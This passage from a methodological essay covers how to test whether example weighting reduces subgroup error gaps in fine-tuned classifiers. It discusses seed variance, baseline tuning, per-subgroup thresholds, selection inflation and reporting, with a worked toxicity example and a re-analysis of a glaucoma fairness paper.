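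Matching works only if the two runs see the data in the same order, which is easy to arrange with loss weights. Sampling or subsetting changes which comments a run sees, so using the same seed does little more than give both runs the same initial values. Hardware effects also limit the benefit of matching, as the same-seed experiments by Qian and colleagues show.

Qian and colleagues suggest that developers can benefit from the variation by training several runs and keeping the one with the smallest gap, provided they test the chosen model properly. For small subgroups, the evidence is discouraging. Amir and colleagues tried to pick seeds that had small gaps on validation data, but for most tasks those gaps had little or no correlation with the gaps on test data. Yahia and colleagues found that the least biased pretraining seed differed between their two benchmarks.

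Picking the best of several runs also distorts comparisons. With σ = 2, the best of seven runs with the same setup will look about 2.7 points better than the average run. If a developer compares the best weighted run with an average unweighted one, weights that have no effect will seem to close more than a quarter of the 10-point gap in the running example.

### Cheaper substitutes for full runs

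Training 14 models may take too much compute, so Ganesh and colleagues propose measuring the gap after each epoch of a single run instead. Since the most recent batches largely determine the gap, each epoch's new data order acts somewhat like a new seed. They compared the gaps from 200 separate runs with those from epochs 100 to 300 of one run, and the two distributions matched well. The cumulative distributions differed by at most 0.07, while a difference of about 0.14 would have been statistically significant with samples of this size.

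This shortcut is harder to use with a pretrained model. Ganesh and colleagues' network had stopped improving by epoch 100, so the later epochs differed mainly in their data order. A typical fine-tuning run lasts only a few epochs, during which the model is still learning and the effect of the weights may be changing. Differences between those epochs would reflect these changes as well as the noise.

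One compromise is to branch the run near its end. The developer trains for two epochs, saves the model, and repeats the third epoch five times with different data orders. This takes seven epochs instead of the 15 for five full runs. The resulting spread leaves out variation from the initial values and the earlier epochs. It could also understate the effect of data order if the learning rate falls towards zero at the end, as it does in many fine-tuning recipes. The developer should therefore check the spread against a few complete runs before using it as σ.

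## Comparing weighting schemes and reporting the result

Repeated runs can show that a weighted recipe differs from an unweighted one, but not that the weights caused the difference. The developer may also have tuned one recipe more carefully or tried more versions of it before choosing the best.

### Tuning the unweighted baseline

A poorly tuned baseline can make a method look better than it is. For *FairPrep*, Schelter, He and colleagues (2019) inspected the code behind Friedler and colleagues' earlier benchmark of fairness methods. Friedler's team had tuned the fairness methods but left the ordinary models at their default settings. They had also chosen hyperparameters, the settings that training doesn't learn, by their scores on the test set. Schelter's team concluded that a lack of tuning often explains why the results of fairness methods varied so much in earlier studies. A poor baseline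 also largely explains the apparent 17-point gain from retraining the last layer on half of the training data, which LaBonte and colleagues later withdrew.

Hyperparameter tuning can change how methods rank. *Different Horses for Different Courses* (Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reran a benchmark of seven methods that add a fairness term to the training objective. The original benchmark used one set of hyperparameters, and the best method was a penalty on the statistical dependence between predictions and the protected attribute. On census data, two other methods matched or beat it under other batch sizes, learning rates and network sizes. With large batches and a high learning rate, most of the strong methods failed to converge, and two previously mediocre ones did well. When the researchers compared only the best trade-offs each method reached in the whole search, several methods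 were competitive on almost every dataset, and all seven were on a small German credit dataset.

*Different Horses for Different Courses* used tabular data and didn't test example weights, but I expect weights to be at least as sensitive to training settings. Learning rate, weight decay and number of epochs all affect how closely a network fits its training data, and so how long the weights influence it. The developer should give the unweighted model the same search over these settings, with the same number of trial runs. If the weighted model gets 12 trials and the unweighted model gets one, the weighted model may look better only because its best result was picked from more runs.

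The weighted and unweighted models also need the same selection rule. A developer who picks the weighted model by worst-cell accuracy and the unweighted one by average accuracy is testing two changes at once. Picking by worst-cell accuracy requires subgroup labels on the validation data, even for methods that train without them, so the report should state whether the developer used the labels in training, selection, or both. Someone without subgroup labels can't expect to reproduce a result that used them to choose the stopping point.

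The test set must not be used for model selection. FairCLIP fine-tunes CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images with text, using an added penalty that pulls the subgroups' scores together. Its developers reported better accuracy and fairness in diagnosing glaucoma, an eye disease, from retinal scans. Bakker, Bernardy and colleagues (2025), in *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"*, found that the published code picked the best model on the test set. They selected on the validation set instead and ran everything three times. With the smaller of two networks, FairCLIP's AUC was 3.8 to 5.9 points below that of ordinary fine-tuning, depending on which attribute the penalty targeted. For Spanish-speaking patients, AUC fell from 62.8 to 50.9, where 50 is chance. Results with the larger network were mixed, and the differences were mostly within the spread between runs. Selection on the test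 set may not fully explain the gap from the original results, since the code also departed from the published formula.

### A threshold for each subgroup

The other baseline is the unweighted model with a separate threshold for each subgroup. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, compared it with five fairness methods that change the data or the training. One of the five, exponentiated gradient, solves a series of weighted training problems. For each of 11 evaluation scenarios, they trained 1,000 models with randomly drawn hyperparameters, then adjusted the thresholds of the most accurate one. In every scenario, the adjusted model matched or beat all the others at every level of error-rate gap, within 95% confidence intervals.

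They think that earlier studies missed this for two reasons. Those studies usually adjusted thresholds until the gap was exactly zero, which is expensive, and compared the result with methods that left some gap. They also compared methods built on different underlying models, so a better model could pass for a better fairness method. Cruz and Hardt remove the second problem with a step they call unprocessing. For the running example, their procedure would be:

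1. Take the weighted model's scores and choose one threshold for A and one for B that maximise overall accuracy on validation data, ignoring the gap.
2. Do the same with the unweighted model's scores, and keep whichever model is more accurate.
3. Adjust that model's two thresholds until its gap on validation data is as large as the gap the weighted model had at first.
4. Compare the two on the test set.

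If the weighted model does better in step 2, the weights have improved the scores, which changing the threshold cannot do. A similar improvement occurred on two of the five census tasks, where the most accurate model came from a method that removes correlations with the attribute from the inputs.

The evidence is limited for a toxicity classifier because Cruz and Hardt used only tabular data, and they name text and images as open questions. Their datasets had between 49,000 and 2.3 million rows, so they could place thresholds precisely. If a developer sets A's threshold so that the model catches 80% of 60 toxic validation comments, the true catch rate at that threshold has a standard deviation of about 5 points. Some laws or policies may also forbid a separate threshold for each subgroup. Still, the baseline doesn't need access to the model's parameters, and *Group Fairness Meets the Black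 Box* (2025) applies this kind of adjustment to closed language models.

### The best of many attempts

If a developer tries 12 weighting schemes that have no real effect on the gap, their measured effects will still differ by chance, and the best will probably look useful. Marchenko and Somov (2026) measured this selection inflation for prompts in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*. They wrote or generated many alternative instructions for the language model Gemma 3 12B and compared each with a simple starting prompt, using the balanced accuracy of the worst group. They reported the gain of the best prompt, as studies of prompt optimisation usually do.

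They compared this gain with the average gain the best prompt would show by chance if no prompt were truly better than the starting one.

| | Civil Comments | MultiNLI | Toxicity in six languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts tried | 36 | 33 | 20 |
| Gain of the best prompt | 1.9 points | 3.8 points | 3.4 points |
| Chance baseline | 2.7 points | 1.4 points | 1.9 points |
| Gain that chance exceeds 5% of the time | 5.0 points | 3.0 points | 4.4 points |

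On Civil Comments, the best weighting scheme gained 1.9 points, which is less than chance alone would give on average, so reporting only the gain would have wrongly suggested an improvement. On MultiNLI, chance alone would be unlikely to produce a gain as large as the best one (p = 0.014).

The inflation is larger for the worst group. On all three benchmarks, the chance baseline was about three times as high for the worst group as for the whole test set, because each group contains only part of the examples. On Civil Comments, the identity with the lowest accuracy in the full test set remained the lowest in fewer than half of the resampled test sets. The number of groups also affects whether a gain is significant. Marchenko and Somov took 22 optimised MultiNLI prompts, 17 of which were significantly better than the starting prompt on the whole test set. When they split the same examples at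 random into ten equal groups and measured the worst group instead, none of the gains were significant, although the predictions hadn't changed. So on the same data, a weighting study with 16 cells may find no improvement where a study with four cells does.

The worst-group metric can also hide a gain. In the multilingual test, one prompt raised accuracy on Amharic, initially the worst language, by 6.1 points. German fell slightly and became the worst language, so the worst-group score rose by only 2.4 points, which wasn't significant. Marchenko and Somov recommend reporting the gain on the initially worst group alongside the gain in the worst-group score.

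### The same bootstrap for weights

Marchenko and Somov studied prompts, not weights, but their method needs only the predictions of each candidate on a common set of examples. For a search over weights, it works like this:

1. Save the predictions of the unweighted model and of all N weighted models on the same comments.
2. Draw a new set of comments by the bootstrap, keeping the size of each cell fixed. Use the same draw for every model.
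3. On this new set, calculate how much each weighted model shrinks the gap compared with the unweighted one, and subtract the amount by which it shrank the gap on the original set. The results vary around zero, as they would if no weights worked.
4. Record the largest of the N results.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times.

The average of the recorded values is the chance baseline. The share of them that is at least as large as the best observed gain is a p-value that accounts for the search. All models share the same draw because their errors overlap, and treating the errors as independent would overstate the inflation from the search.

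For the running example, the size of the problem follows from the earlier standard error of 4.7 points for the change in the gap, which assumes that two models disagree on 10% of the toxic comments. If the weighted models also disagree with each other that often, the changes for any two of them have a correlation of 0.5, because both use the same baseline. If no weights have any real effect, the best result will be:

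| Weighted models tried | Average apparent reduction in the gap | Reduction that chance exceeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7.8 points |
| 5 | 3.9 points | 10.5 points |
| 12 | 5.4 points | 11.8 points |
| 36 | 7.1 points | 13.2 points |

If a developer compares 12 weighting schemes that have no effect, they should expect the best one to appear to close more than half of the 10-point gap by chance. Even a scheme that appeared to close the gap completely would not be distinguishable from chance.

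Marchenko and Somov sent every prompt to the same fixed model, but each weighting scheme requires a new training run, which adds variation. If the developer has several runs per scheme, step 2 should also resample the runs. With one run per scheme, the bootstrap measures only the noise from the comments, so the true chance baseline may be higher than the bootstrap estimate.

The cleanest solution is to search on validation data and evaluate only the winner on the test set. The winner's validation result is inflated, but its test result isn't. Published tables deserve some suspicion for the same reason. A paper that scores eight weighting methods on the test set and bolds the best has selected from N = 8 results, regardless of how it used the validation data.

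A gain that passes these checks may still be specific to one model. Marchenko and Somov found four prompts that significantly helped the initially worst group on Gemma. None helped on either of two other language models, and three of the eight results were significant losses. The equivalent test for weights is to apply the chosen scheme to a second pretrained model.

### What papers report

Most of the systematic evidence on reporting comes from medical imaging. In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) examined 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading conference in the field. More than 80% claimed that their method beat the others, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers tested whether the difference was significant. In the classification papers, the median lead over the second-best method was one percentage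 point of accuracy, and the median test set had 500 images. The researchers estimated that 86% of these papers had more than a 5% chance of having ranked the top two methods wrongly, and 58% had more than a 30% chance. They didn't have the papers' predictions, so they assumed how often two models are right about the same images, but other plausible assumptions gave similar results.

An earlier paper from the same group, *Confidence intervals uncovered* (2024), found that more than half of the 221 segmentation papers it reviewed reported no measure of variability, and only one reported confidence intervals. These figures do not cover subgroup results, which come from even smaller test sets.

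The same problem occurs outside medicine. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) re-evaluated small language models whose mathematical ability had reportedly improved through reinforcement learning. On a 30-question test, the reported improvements fell within the range of variation the original model showed when only the evaluation's random seed changed. The researchers recommend averaging at least ten evaluation runs.

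*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) calls for at least ten seeds per configuration, or 30 if the effect is small. It also calls for confidence intervals on the differences between methods, instead of separate intervals for each method, and a correction when a paper reports many tests. Conference checklists are less demanding. The checklist in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) asks whether the paper gives error bars or other information about statistical significance for its main claims. Authors could truthfully answer yes without reporting the size of their smallest subgroup.

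The guidance closest to subgroup disparity comes from speech recognition. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, begin with a puzzle: some studies find that speech recognisers do worse for women, some find the opposite, and others find both. They blame the methods more than the models. Their main recommendations are:

- Average the errors of each speaker first, and then average over speakers, because recordings of the same person are not independent.
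- Count speakers when judging sample size. If error rates vary by 15 points between speakers, detecting a 10-point gap takes about 35 speakers per subgroup, and recording each speaker for longer doesn't remove the need.
- Check whether subgroups differ in recording quality, in the difficulty of what they say, or in other attributes.
- Report an insignificant result as insignificant.

The researchers tested this advice on Fair-speech, a dataset of voice commands from 593 speakers. In the raw data, men had about twice the error rate of women, and people aged 31 to 45 had a higher error rate than every other age group, which has no obvious explanation. When the researchers compared only subgroups that differed in a single attribute, the age difference vanished and the gender difference was no longer statistically significant. The men in the dataset were much more likely than the women to be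 Black, and Black speakers had higher error rates whatever their other attributes, so reweighting this data by sex would have targeted the wrong attribute.

I disagree with their recommendation to exclude speakers with extreme error rates. In the case study they also drop noisy recordings, even though they note that poorer speakers are more likely to record in noise. These exclusions could remove part of the disparity, so a report should give results both with and without them.

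*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) gives bootstrap intervals for four of the ethnic groups in Fair-speech, which is more than most papers do. But it resamples recordings rather than speakers, so its intervals are probably too narrow. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey, recommends resampling whole speakers for this reason.

### A sample report

None of these guides was written for example weights, so the report on a weighted model also needs the training and test counts of every cell, the weight formula, the largest weight, and the effective sample size. Without these, a reader can't tell how much the result depends on a few hundred examples. The report should also include every cell's error rate before and after reweighting, to show which cells improved or got worse, and the number of configurations tried, to show how much selection took place.

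Suppose the developer in the running example has 2,000 validation comments in addition to the test set. The report might read as follows.

> We fine-tuned one pretrained model on 10,000 comments, with and without weights. Subgroup A has 300 toxic and 700 harmless training comments, and subgroup B has 900 and 8,100. Each comment's weight is 0.5 + 0.125 / (its cell's share of the data), where a cell is a combination of subgroup and label. The weights range from 0.65 for harmless comments in B to 4.67 for toxic comments in A, and the effective sample size is 5,930. We tried 12 configurations with weights and 12 without, running each once. From each set, we chose the configuration with the highest worst-cell accuracy on the validation data, using subgroup labels in both cases, and trained it with five new seeds. As another baseline, we lowered the unweighted models' threshold for A from 0.5 to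 0.42, which gave them the same validation gap as the weighted models. We used the test set once, after making all these choices.

| Error rate, average of five runs | Test comments | Unweighted | Weighted | Change in points (95% interval) | Unweighted, lower threshold in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments missed, A | 60 | 30.0% | 26.0% | −4 (−11 to +3) | 24.7% |
| Toxic comments missed, B | 180 | 20.0% | 21.0% | +1 (−3 to +5) | 20.0% |
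| Harmless comments flagged, A | 140 | 8.0% | 10.0% | +2 (−1 to +5) | 10.9% |
| Harmless comments flagged, B | 1,620 | 1.0% | 1.2% | +0.2 (−0.2 to +0.6) | 1.0% |
| Gap in toxic comments missed | | 10.0 points | 5.0 points | −5 (−13 to +3) | 4.7 points |

> The intervals in the table come from resampling the test comments and the training runs together. For the change in the gap, resampling only the comments gives −12 to +2, and resampling only the runs gives −11 to +1. This test could reliably detect only changes of about 11 points or more, which is larger than the whole gap. The weights may have reduced the gap, left it unchanged or slightly increased it. A lower threshold for A did about as well on the test set without any retraining. We don't recommend the weighted model on this evidence, and we plan to label more toxic comments from A.

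A more exciting headline for the same results, "Reweighting halves the gap while accuracy falls by only 0.3 points," would have correct figures but omit the interval, the threshold baseline and the size of the fall in A's misses, which is 2.4 comments per run.

### Checking a published claim

*Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis* uses LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, to diagnose glaucoma from 7,000 retinal images. It compares an unweighted loss with one that weights each ethnic group by the inverse of its frequency, and also tests a penalty on the accuracy gap, alone and together with the weights. The fairness metric is the highest group accuracy minus the lowest. According to the abstract, the weights reduced disparities by 69% while maintaining 53.15% overall accuracy.

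The paper reports accuracies but not the number of test patients in each ethnic group. Its percentages exactly match the following counts, out of 2,000 test patients.

| Correct diagnoses | Non-Hispanic (1,816) | Hispanic (76) | Unknown (108) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 970 | 43 | 57 | 3.80 points |
| Weighted | 965 | 41 | 57 | 1.17 points |
| Penalty on the gap | 971 | 44 | 56 | 6.04 points |
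| Weights and penalty | 969 | 43 | 57 | 3.80 points |

The 69% reduction in disparity comes from two fewer correct diagnoses among Hispanic patients, 41 with the weighted model compared with 43 with the unweighted one. Both models diagnosed 57 patients of unknown ethnicity correctly. Neither group gained correct diagnoses, even though the weights increased the influence of both. Hispanic patients were the best-served group before weighting, although the paper presents them as the group that needs help, so the disparity shrank only because the model did worse on them.

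A net change of two patients could also easily be due to chance. An exact paired test would give a p-value of at least 0.5, however many Hispanic patients the two models disagreed on. If the models disagree on 10% of patients, reliably detecting a change of this proportion would take about 1,100 Hispanic test patients, and the test set has only 76.

The original gap may not exist either. If all three groups had the same true accuracy of 53.5%, a test set with these counts would show an average gap of 7.3 points, and every gap in the table is smaller. The paper describes it as surprising that the penalty gave a gap of 6.04 points at medium strength but about 2 points at a weaker and a stronger setting, and attributes this to over-optimisation of the minority group. Compared with the unweighted model, the model trained with the medium penalty got one more Hispanic patient right and one more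 patient of unknown ethnicity wrong, which is enough to produce the whole increase.

The results for race show a similar pattern. Combining the weights and the penalty reduced the racial gap from 4.36 to 1.74 points, which the paper reports as a 60% reduction. *MultiFair* (2025) lists 1,537 White, 305 Black and 158 Asian test patients for what appears to be the same dataset and split. With those counts, chance alone would give an average gap of 4.9 points. Only the gap between men and women, at 4.51 points, is about two standard errors from zero, and the combined method reduced it only slightly, to 3.89 points.

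The low overall accuracy is a bigger concern than any of the gaps. According to *MultiFair*, 50.5% of the patients in the dataset have glaucoma, so a model that always answered "glaucoma" would be right about half the time. The fine-tuned models are right 53 to 54% of the time. Bakker and colleagues trained a linear classifier on CLIP's unmodified image features, apparently for the same patients, and reached an AUC of 0.76. That would correspond to an accuracy of roughly 70% if the scores of sick and healthy patients follow bell curves of equal width. A model that is barely better than guessing can easily be equally accurate across groups, because random guessing is right about half the time in every group.

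Outsiders can check the paper because it states the weight formula, the cap of 10 on the weights, the seed, the learning rate and the accuracy of each group. It also acknowledges that small subgroups can produce very noisy estimates. But it reports only one training run per model, all with the same seed, and gives no intervals. In the three-run experiments by Bakker and colleagues with the larger network, the standard deviation of the AUC for Hispanic patients was 0.7 points after ordinary fine-tuning and 9.5 points for one version of FairCLIP. The paper has no threshold baseline, and it recommends a penalty strength based on the reported gaps, without describing a separate selection on the 1,000 validation images.

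Accuracy also doesn't separate missed cases from false alarms, which matter differently to a patient who may go blind. The paper prefers accuracy to equalized odds on the grounds that two groups could both have a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%, yet have accuracies of 70% and 90%. This is impossible, because those rates give an accuracy of 80% in any group, whatever its share of sick patients.

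Finally, it is unclear whether the weights apply to each patient's loss or to each group's average loss. After the cap, they are 10 for Hispanic patients and patients of unknown ethnicity, and 1.1 for everyone else. If they multiply each patient's loss, a Hispanic patient counts nine times as much as a non-Hispanic one, and the effective sample size is about 2,500 out of 7,000. But the published formula multiplies each group's average loss. Taken literally, this makes a Hispanic patient count about 190 times as much and reduces the effective sample size to about 750.

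The evidence supports only a much shorter claim. In one training run, the weighted model diagnosed 1,063 of 2,000 patients correctly, compared with 1,070 for the unweighted model, and the test set was too small to show whether the weights changed the gap between ethnic groups.
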